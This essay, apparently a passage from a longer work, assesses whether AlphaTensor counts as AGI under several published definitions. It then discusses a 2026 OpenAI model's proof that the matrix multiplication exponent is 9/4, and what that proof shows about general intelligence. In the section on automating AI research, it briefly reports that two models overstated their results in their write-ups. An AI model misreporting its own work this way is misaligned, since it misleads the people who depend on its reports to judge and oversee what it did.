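If people may use computers, AlphaTensor was superhuman at 5 × 5 for less than two weeks, and at 4 × 4 they matched it. Kauers and Moosbauer derived their 95-multiplication scheme for 5 × 5 from AlphaTensor's own, but they also beat AlphaTensor at 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 without starting from its scheme. Stockfish's rating is more stable because chess forbids players to consult a program, a rule that mathematical research doesn't have.

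If the humans have to work by hand, AlphaTensor remains superhuman, as nobody is known to have found a 47-multiplication scheme that way. By the same standard, the random walk on the flip graph also outperforms all humans, but whether the walk belongs at level 5 depends on whether it counts as AI. Calculators are at level 0 although they are better at arithmetic than anyone alive, presumably because they work too simply to count as AI. The table could therefore put a trained network and a random walk five levels apart for finding equally short schemes, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of judging what a system can do and not how it does it.

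In the week it was published, AlphaTensor could reasonably be described as "Superhuman Narrow AI" for the matrix sizes where it performed best. "Exceptional" is perhaps a better description for the months after that. Neither rating brings it closer to being classified as general AI.

Morris and colleagues also rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale from tools that people fully control to agents that act alone. A "consultant" on this scale does a substantial part of the work, but only when a person calls on it. AlphaTensor fits this description fairly well, so a system can be near the top of the table for performance and still leave most decisions to people.

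### A score out of 100

The levels leave a large gap because their inventors did not say which tasks a general system must master. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to fill it in *A Definition of AGI*. They define an AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by statistically analyzing about a century of test results to find which human abilities go together. Most modern intelligence tests rely on this theory.

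The list has ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, and a system with 100 per cent is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. They did not score AlphaTensor, but their instructions are detailed enough to work out what it would get:

| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 | 0 |
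| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | solve a word problem about pens | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 | 0 or 1 |
| Working memory | append a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Storing long-term memories | recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | list many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 | 0 or 1 |
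| Vision | find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hearing | write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | copy a text against the clock | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 0 to 2 |

AlphaTensor scores zero for mathematics even though it discovered better ways to multiply matrices. The tests cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, with one point in each for rudimentary skill and another for proficiency. One of the easiest questions is "What is 2,405 times 61?" AlphaTensor has no way to take in the question. It also could not give the answer, 146,705, because the coefficients it can output in ordinary arithmetic run only from −2 to 2.

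A generous examiner might award AlphaTensor two points elsewhere. The first could be for planning, a part of reasoning that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. AlphaTensor's moves in TensorGame are such a sequence, but the reasoning tests are meant for problems that a system cannot solve from habit, and AlphaTensor had trained on its problem for a week. The second could be for retrieval, which includes thinking of several solutions to a practical problem. AlphaTensor produced thousands of different schemes for 4 × 4 matrices, but the test's example is an everyday problem, listing ways to get a reluctant child to go to school.

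Even with full marks for mathematics, AlphaTensor would score at most 12 per cent, less than half of GPT-4's score. Each ability counts for at most 10 per cent and the standard is a well-educated adult, so a system that settled every open question about matrix multiplication would earn no more for mathematics than GPT-5 did for competition problems and calculus. Under this definition, a discovery can be evidence of general intelligence only indirectly, if the system needed several of the ten abilities to make it.

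Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally but acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-4's score would rise from 27 to 41 per cent and GPT-5's from 57 to 74. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that produces a single number, another that is about as plausible gives a very different one. This is a serious problem for measuring how far GPT-5 was from AGI. It makes almost no difference to AlphaTensor, which has next to nothing in every category and so scores badly under any reasonable weighting.

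The total can also mislead because a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile. They also warn that developers can hide a missing ability behind a strong one, for example by giving a model that cannot remember its last task an enormous amount of text to read at the start of each new one. In August 2026 their project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had since released much stronger models.

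Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their framework. They cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow technology can be extremely profitable, as the iPhone was. By this reasoning, AlphaTensor would not become an AGI if its algorithms saved data centres $100 billion.

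### The case that AGI is already here

By early 2026 language models could do far more than GPT-4. In February the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a commentary in Nature that such models already had general intelligence by reasonable standards. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their definition, which requires sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. They judge what is sufficient by comparison with clear cases, above all people.

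Chen and his colleagues argue that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines the same way. Their commentary gives no exact threshold or decisive test. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the commentary, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals at olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues hold that the best language models had passed the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would exclude almost every human.

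AlphaTensor's discovery does not place it in the top tier. The tiers are increasingly strong evidence of the same thing, broad competence, and a discovery by a system that lacks literacy, conversation and practical reasoning is not evidence of that. The discovery was also hardly revolutionary, since it saved only two multiplications, in characteristic 2. In the commentary's comparison, which applies directly to systems like AlphaTensor, people are clear cases of general intelligence, while "a pocket calculator lacks it, despite superhuman ability at calculations" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous).

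The commentary also dismisses many other requirements. A system does not need goals of its own, since the Oracle of Delphi would have been intelligent if it had answered every question correctly but only when asked. It does not need a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. It does not need to learn quickly, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength plays as well as one who took one year. By these criteria, AlphaTensor falls short solely because it lacks breadth. Its dependence on people to start it, its lack of senses and its billion practice positions, which count heavily against it under Chollet's definition, do not disqualify it.

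In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, could pass any written test, but the intelligence would belong to the people who compiled it. Maudlin therefore thinks it matters how an answer was produced. For example, a text file containing a 47-multiplication scheme provides a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices just as AlphaTensor did. Chen and his colleagues could again appeal to breadth, replying that nobody would be fooled after asking the file a second question, and that no real machine could store a table large enough to answer every question.

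### The reply from Marcus and his colleagues

Nature also published a short response, and Gary Marcus later posted a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and his colleagues mistake high test scores for general intelligence. A test isolates one skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train a system on material that closely resembles it. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform when circumstances change.

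They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the models tended to give a confident verdict while people tended to hold back.

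AlphaTensor fits this argument closely. It handles tensors of several sizes much as the pigeons handled new photographs, by extending a skill within the kind of task it was trained on. Random walks also reached 47 multiplications, which shows that different processes can produce the same result. Language models had by then solved some of the problems that Paul Erdős left behind, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that certain problems stay open because they are obscure rather than deep. Kauers gave much the same explanation for why nobody had beaten Strassen's scheme for 4 × 4 matrices. That explanation is weaker for a question that generations of specialists have worked on, such as the value of the exponent ω.

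The reply is weaker where it relies on economic evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms earn meaningful returns from it. These figures depend on how quickly firms reorganise their work as well as on what the models can do. Morris and her colleagues had good reason to separate potential from deployment, because even a very capable system would leave productivity unchanged if nobody used it.

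Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher in AI and the humanities, objects to the commentary for a different reason. Developers optimise language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so treating that text as a sign of thought is circular. Salvaggio makes an exception for tasks with a clear criterion of success. Because code either runs or does not, a machine that behaves as if it can write code is hard to distinguish from one that can. AlphaTensor's task also has a clear criterion, since its schemes are correct regardless of opinion. Its skill is therefore less open to doubt than a chatbot's apparent understanding, but that skill is limited to finding schemes, and their correctness does not make it any broader.

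### Whether people are general

Chen and his colleagues mention the view that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Later that month, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, defended a similar view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They hold that human intelligence is specialised because evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are missing.

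Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen as their main example. Many consider him the best chess player in history, but an ordinary programmer can now write a program that plays much better. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest. If they are right, superhuman performance is only a modest achievement in any field that evolution did not prepare us for. Decomposing tensors is surely such a field, so AlphaTensor's improvement on the human record would be stronger evidence of human weakness than of the program's intelligence.

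Goldfeder and colleagues also consider specialisation desirable. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than every other on all possible problems, and note that training a system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. They use AlphaFold as an example of a good specialist and see no reason why an AI that predicts protein structures should also do laundry. The same argument could apply to AlphaTensor, in which case its narrowness is not a defect and it should not be judged by whether it is an AGI.

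Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to this line of argument, with support from Elon Musk. He thinks it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the brain is general in the sense that, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

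That answer is correct but proves less than it seems to, because a person and AlphaTensor may both cover a negligible fraction of all possible problems while the person's fraction is still vastly larger. The theorem has a similar limitation. It covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern to learn, while the problems people care about have a great deal in common. AlphaEvolve is awkward for both sides. It used general language models and beat the specialist AlphaTensor at 4 × 4 multiplication in ordinary arithmetic, but it did so by developing a specialised search program, which is roughly how Goldfeder and colleagues expect successful general systems to work.

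One proposal is to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that they cannot. Such a system is judged by how quickly it acquires new skills instead of by how general it is. AlphaTensor does poorly by this standard too, because people would have to redo much of its design for each new task.

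### Intelligence without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence can be ranked on a single line. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are very many kinds of goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against each other, they conclude that intelligence has an enormous number of dimensions. People who take AlphaTensor for a superintelligence often seem to picture a single line, with insects near the bottom, humans higher up, and a system that beats all humans above them.

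Unless some abilities are weighed against others, one system can be ranked above another only if it is at least as good at everything. AlphaTensor is better than any unaided person at finding certain matrix multiplication schemes, but worse at conversation, navigation, cooking and almost everything else. Neither ranks above the other in this strict sense, so there is no single human level that AlphaTensor could have passed.

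The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term "savant" for systems with superhuman ability in some areas and large deficits in others. She applies it to chatbots, which integrate many kinds of information but fail at things most adults find easy. She warns that people who expect AI with ordinary human abilities to arrive before superintelligence might be caught off guard. AlphaTensor is an extreme case of the same combination, but it doesn't integrate different kinds of information, so it lacks the breadth that makes chatbots hard to classify.

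Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric", even though they compare such judgements to a dolphin's low opinion of people who cannot find their way by echolocation. If every intelligence is narrow in some ways, calling AlphaTensor narrow might seem similarly prejudiced. But we can judge one system narrower than another without a single scale, just as we can see that a hammer has fewer uses than a workshop without scoring either.

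### Where the positions agree

These writers disagree about language models, and some of them reject the question, but none of their positions would make AlphaTensor an AGI:

| Position | Language models in early 2026 | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and his colleagues | have general intelligence | lacks breadth, like a calculator |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | do well on tests but lack flexibility and reliability | does well on one kind of test |
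| Goldfeder and colleagues | not general, and neither are people | a good specialist that cannot adapt by itself |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | broader than chess programs, probably narrower than people | narrow by almost any measure |

Language models divide them because these models attempt nearly everything, with uneven success. Judging such a model requires deciding how much breadth is enough, how much failure to tolerate and whether to consider how it produces its answers. AlphaTensor attempts only one kind of problem, so none of those decisions affects the verdict on it. Most people who believed in 2026 that AGI had arrived therefore had no use for AlphaTensor as evidence, and citing it would have weakened their case.

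The claims of September 2026 followed the same pattern. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to the "AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. The most discussed evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system must work out for itself what the goal is and how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

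*AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "What would count as AGI really arriving?"; 吴, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, did not claim that Astra was an AGI. Astra's scores on other tests, according to the article, include 97.6 per cent on very hard mathematics problems but only 41.4 per cent on a test that resembles ordinary office procedures. The article compares the excitement with the reactions to Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo, when people also took success under clear rules for a sign that general intelligence was near. The comparison is only partly fair, because each of those systems could do only one thing. ARC-AGI-3 at least tries to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar situations, and AlphaTensor could not have attempted any of its environments.

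### The charge of moving the goalposts

Defenders of AlphaTensor may suspect that no achievement would satisfy the critics, a complaint that Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* presents. Before 1997 many people regarded chess as a proxy for thinking, but it suddenly mattered less after Deep Blue's victory. In 2025 GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and the news attracted little attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine acquires an ability that seemed uniquely human, we reclassify that ability as mechanical to keep our special status. By this account, AlphaTensor's critics began to regard discovering algorithms as mechanical as soon as a machine had done it.

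The complaint has some historical truth, but it does not fit AlphaTensor, because the definitions required breadth from the start. Good required it in 1965 and Gubrud in 1997, Pennachin and Goertzel counted theorem-proving programs as narrow AI, and Legg and Hutter gave Deep Blue a very low rating in 2007. Anyone who applied these definitions unchanged in October 2022 would have called AlphaTensor narrow. None of these writers had named finding a better way to multiply matrices as a test of general intelligence, so nobody had to withdraw such a test afterwards.

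The defender could make a better argument, that the term AGI was itself a moved goalpost, since researchers adopted it partly because programs like Deep Blue had met the older standard. But people can revise a standard because they have learned something about the task, without any prejudice against machines. Deep Blue's victory showed that chess is not a reasonable test of the wider abilities that human players use. The correction came even faster for the 47-multiplication scheme, because a program that uses a random walk and learns nothing found one within days.

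The complaint that skeptics keep redefining AGI is more convincing in the dispute about language models. Scientific American says that machines now have to excel at doctoral-level mathematics, fiction and the stock market, and Chen and his colleagues also object to such demands because no individual person meets them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that it is the people announcing AGI who redefine it, by replacing flexibility with test results or economic output. The money at stake gives both sides a reason for suspicion. Under an October 2025 agreement, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on when OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts has to verify the declaration.

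Critics who deny that AlphaTensor is AGI because it lacks breadth cannot consistently dismiss another system by calling each of its abilities narrow, because each human ability could be called narrow too. If a single system could do most of what an educated person can do, including learning new tasks without help from its developers, it would have the breadth these critics found missing in AlphaTensor, and they would need a different objection.

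## How an OpenAI model settled the matrix multiplication exponent in 2026

AlphaTensor never addressed the exponent ω, which describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. By the autumn of 2026, human theorists, with a little help from AlphaEvolve, had spent half a century lowering the upper bound to about 2.3712. An unreleased OpenAI model then lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, and OpenAI published the proof on 6 October. On 24 November OpenAI published the model's proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

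The drop from 2.3712 to 2.25 is very large for this field. If two methods differed only in these exponents, the one with the lower exponent would need less than a fifth as many operations to multiply matrices with a million rows. By the same measure, the improvement of August 2026 had saved 0.2 per cent of the operations.

### Packing matrix products into polynomial products

A polynomial with a coefficients can be multiplied by one with b coefficients using a + b − 1 multiplications instead of ab. The product has a + b − 1 coefficients, so its values at that many points determine it. A program can evaluate both polynomials at a + b − 1 fixed points, multiply the two values at each point and reconstruct the product from the results. This count leaves out multiplications by fixed constants, because for large blocks they take as little computation as additions.

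The model's proof hides matrix products inside a polynomial product. Suppose we want to multiply the numbers 3 and 5 by 2, multiply them by 4, and also compute 5 × 7 + 3 × 1. These are three small matrix products, two of a column by a single number and one of a row by a column, and they take six multiplications in all. Now let ε be a very small number and multiply

(3 + 5z)(2 + 7εz + εz² + 4z³)

The result has these coefficients:

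| Power of z | 1 | z | z² | z³ | z⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 6 | 10 + 21ε | 38ε | 12 + 5ε | 20 |

The two polynomials have two and four coefficients, so five multiplications are enough. As ε shrinks, the outer coefficients approach 6, 10, 12 and 20, and dividing the middle one by ε gives 38. The 2 and the 4 are far enough apart to leave a gap in the product, where the third calculation fits. That calculation also adds terms to the neighbouring coefficients, but these contain ε and therefore vanish. A standard technique from 1980 then removes ε, with too few extra multiplications to affect the exponent.

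All three calculations use the numbers 3 and 5, but the parts of a large matrix product need separate inputs. OpenAI's proof therefore includes a way to separate calculations that share an input. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule about the worth of calculations, meaning the number of multiplications the textbook method would use for them. Multiplying two n × n matrices is worth n³ and takes about n^ω multiplications by the best possible method, so r multiplications can do work worth at most r^(3/ω). The rule is that the worth of calculations packed together adds up even if they share an input. In the example, five multiplications do work worth six, so 6 ≤ 5^(3/ω). This gives ω ≤ 2.695, already below Strassen's 2.807.

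An identity that Strassen published in 1987 does much better. It multiplies three numbers a1, a2 and a3 by p and also computes a1q1 + a2q2 + a3q3, using only these four products:

- a1(p + εq1)
- a2(p + εq2)
- a3(p + εq3)
- (a1 + a2 + a3)p

Subtracting the last from the sum of the others leaves ε times the wanted sum. Using four multiplications for work worth six gives a bound of about 2.321. Doğan and colleagues note that this is lower than any bound produced by decades of work with a more elaborate tensor. Specialists had known the identity for almost forty years but lacked the rule.

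*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) contains a short derivation that uses longer polynomials to bring the bound down to 9/4. It starts with two polynomials with p coefficients each. Lengthening the second to 4p − 1 coefficients at least triples the worth of their product, because three calculations, each worth as much as the original, then fit inside it. The roughly 3p extra coefficients therefore add at least twice the original worth, so on average each adds at least about 2/(3p) of it. A further packing shows that each extra coefficient adds no more than the one before it, so the first must add at least the average. Lengthening both polynomials by one coefficient therefore raises the worth by a fraction of at least about 4/(3p), which makes the worth grow at least as fast as p^(4/3). But the product takes only 2p − 1 multiplications, so p^(4/3) can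 be at most (2p − 1)^(3/ω). For large p, this requires 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, so ω ≤ 9/4.

### What mathematicians added in October

OpenAI's proof covered only the complex numbers, and it showed that fast algorithms exist without giving one. Mathematicians filled both gaps within weeks. Houxi Lü extended the key step to every characteristic, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved the bound over every field, including the single-bit arithmetic of AlphaTensor's best-known scheme. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave explicit algorithms. Pass's algorithm, much like Strassen's, applies one fixed identity for blocks recursively, but Pass calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous.

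Doğan and colleagues listed seven other papers that had simplified or extended the proof by 9 November. They also wrote their own version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The 2026 papers build on the model's proof, whereas Kauers and Moosbauer had matched AlphaTensor without relying on its work. None of the 2026 papers got below 9/4. Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of the same ingredients could, but left open whether a different approach might.

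### Why no method can beat 9/4

Proving an upper bound takes only one good method, while proving a lower bound means ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of. Maier reports that the best earlier lower bounds were only a fixed multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², which left ω = 2 possible. Many researchers expected ω to be 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted the exponent to be two "because it's beautiful".

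The 111-page November preprint argues by contradiction. A simpler argument of the same type shows that no program can shorten every computer file by a tenth. If one could, we could run it repeatedly until almost nothing was left of any file, which is impossible. In the preprint, a matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 takes the place of the program, and networks of simple components take the place of the files.

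These networks test whether all the words in a list are different, and each component handles at most three bits. One way to do this is to sort the list, which puts equal words next to each other. The model proved that the size of a network per bit of input must be at least a fixed power of the word length, even if the network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to rebuild a network at a smaller size, then rebuild the result in the same way, and so on. Enough rounds would bring the size below the proven minimum, so no such method can exist.

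*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) summarises and extends the geometric argument behind the value 9/4. In a matrix product, each pair of the three matrices A, B and C shares an index. For example, A and C share the row number. The proof gives every shared index a weight, which behaves like the distance between the two matrices that share it. If A, B and C are at the tips of a star with three arms of length 1, each pair is at distance 2, so the three distances add up to 6. Ordinary multiplications correspond to an index that all three matrices share, and its weight in this arrangement is 8/3. Dividing 6 by 8/3 gives 9/4.

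OpenAI's formal version in Lean establishes the exponent over every field for programs that add, subtract and multiply. The preprint also allows division and gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices of every size. This bound is weak for small matrices. It is only 12 for 4 × 4 matrices, so it doesn't show whether anyone can improve on AlphaTensor's 47, and it exceeds the older bound of 2.5n² only for matrices with more than about 625 rows.

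Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the proof's lower bound for testing whether all the words in a list are different also answered a question from the 1970s. This bound grows faster than the input, while all earlier lower bounds for Boolean circuits on problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to it. OpenAI had overlooked this result, which two outside mathematicians noticed after publication.

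Neither proof makes any computer faster. Both concern how the number of arithmetic operations grows as matrices get ever larger, and *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* ("Matrix multiplication problem cracked by AI?", 2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), warns readers not to expect faster graphics processors. AlphaTensor, an earlier and much narrower system, has more practical value because its schemes sped up matrix multiplication on two kinds of chip.

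### What OpenAI has disclosed about the model

The proofs are part of a collection of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that OpenAI released on 6 October. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 of the families, whose subjects include number theory, geometry, topology, computational complexity and mathematical physics. After additions on 24 November, 凤凰网 counted 730 manuscripts in 375 families, with formal proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results.

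In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI attributes the collection to an "internal frontier model" and says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Constantin names two exceptions to the standard procedure, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, and neither involves matrices.

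In September, the same model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, in a far larger effort. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that some 10,000 agents worked in parallel and that the model is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells. The agents took 88 hours, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

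The model is probably general-purpose. "Frontier model" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose systems, and OpenAI says it is working towards a responsible release so that scientists can use it. There is also a precedent in the solutions to ten mathematical problems that OpenAI presented in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) recounts that they came from an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major product. But most of these facts would also fit a system trained mainly to prove theorems. The October announcement describes neither the training nor any results outside mathematics, so outsiders cannot yet test the model's breadth.

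The lack of information about training also matters because anyone who treats a proof as evidence of a model's intelligence would want to know which of the proof's ideas were already in the training data. The question came up in a dispute unrelated to matrices. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, and Buckmaster says the company did not answer a second question about training.

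### The two systems compared

| | AlphaTensor, 2022 | OpenAI's model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people prepared | a game, a network for tensors, 5 million examples, about 100,000 equivalent versions of the problem | usually one prompt |
| What it produced | schemes for particular small sizes | theorems about all sizes, with proofs |
| Can it show that nothing better exists? | no | yes |
| Other problems | a few related operations, after people rebuilt parts of it | about 4,000 set, results in 375 families |
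| How people check the results | add up the terms | formal proof for some, reading for the rest |
| Computing | about a week on 1,600 processors, plus training | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average |
| Faster chips | yes, on two kinds | no |

The compute comparison is very rough because it leaves out the compute used to train OpenAI's model, which was presumably much more than was used to train AlphaTensor. But that training served thousands of problems, rather than one family of them as AlphaTensor's did.

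People still contributed a good deal in 2026. They had defined the exponent, developed the theory of tensors that both proofs depend on, and chosen which problems to set and which results to publish. People made the same contributions to AlphaTensor, although much of the theory was unnecessary for it. But for AlphaTensor, thirteen people also turned the mathematical question into something a machine could work on. If the matrix papers followed OpenAI's usual procedure, the model did that step alone, and it connected matrices with polynomials in the first proof and with tests for repeated words in the second.

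The discrete Fourier transform shows the same contrast. AlphaTensor had rediscovered the transform for three short lengths. On the evening of the 9/4 result, OpenAI also released a proof that the minimum number of linear gates for the transform at every length N is about N√(log N), up to small factors. The standard method, which dates from the 1960s, uses about N log N.

OpenAI's proof of the upper bound may also contain a qualitatively new algorithmic idea, which Kauers said in 2022 would be a game changer. Amanov and colleagues, who specialize in this theory, write that the proof uses "new ideas". The rule for separating calculations seems to be one, since it extracts a record from an identity that everybody in the field knew. Specialists had worked on ω for half a century, so lack of effort cannot explain why people had missed the rule.

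### Is this the evidence that AlphaTensor was not?

AlphaTensor's success was weak evidence of general ability because its designers had supplied the breadth and because a random walk could reach the same scheme. Neither objection applies to the 9/4 proof. A single system worked on fluids, prime numbers, circuits and matrices with little preparation for each, and no known simple search produces such proofs. It is also less likely that OpenAI just picked a problem that suited its methods. The company has disclosed that it set 4,000 problems, and there is roughly one published family for every eleven of them. A lucky choice of problem could hardly explain several hundred successes.

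The model also disproved the widespread belief that ω is 2, which it would have absorbed if it only repeated its training material.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, responded to the November preprint in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), published the day after he saw it. The value 9/4 shocked him less than the existence of any proof that ω is greater than 2. He had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He now thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far away, and he writes that the week felt much as he had always imagined "the beginning of an AI singularity" would. He adds that Anthropic released major proofs of its own within days, so the ability is not limited to one company's model.

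The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive even before the exponent was settled. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, on 13 November, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

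Patel's inference assumes that mathematics is a good guide to other work, which there are reasons to doubt. A proof is text, it is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. A researcher who invents a way to train neural networks has to run costly experiments and interpret ambiguous results. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

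Some weaknesses are much more elementary. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to answer correctly every time across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The test is somewhat biased against models, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, an employer would worry about a person who couldn't consistently answer one in seven easy questions.

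Neither study tested OpenAI's internal model, which may well be better at both tasks. They show that the public models of the same period, which were also very good at mathematics, could still have poor research judgement and unreliable vision. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern strange intelligence.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, drew a more cautious conclusion than Patel from the same autumn's events. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, three days after the 9/4 preprint, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. A one-in-five chance of such an explosion within about two years is still high. Erdil and Patel disagree mainly about how fast AI's success will spread from mathematics to everything else, which a proof about matrices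 cannot settle.

The 9/4 proof is therefore strong evidence of general *mathematical* ability, which AlphaTensor never had. It is also good supporting evidence of artificial general intelligence, but it doesn't test whether the model can do most of what an educated person can, which is the main requirement in the definitions. The direct way to test that is to give the model those tasks. If OpenAI releases the model, people will be able to do so, and the results will be better evidence of its generality than many more theorems would be.

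### Far beyond people in one field

On the separate question of superintelligence, the model seems to be strongly superhuman at proving theorems by the grades in Yudkowsky's article. No mathematician has settled questions in so many fields, let alone in an average of three hours each. Some of AlphaTensor's records were later beaten, but nobody can improve on the model's answer for the exponent because it is exact.

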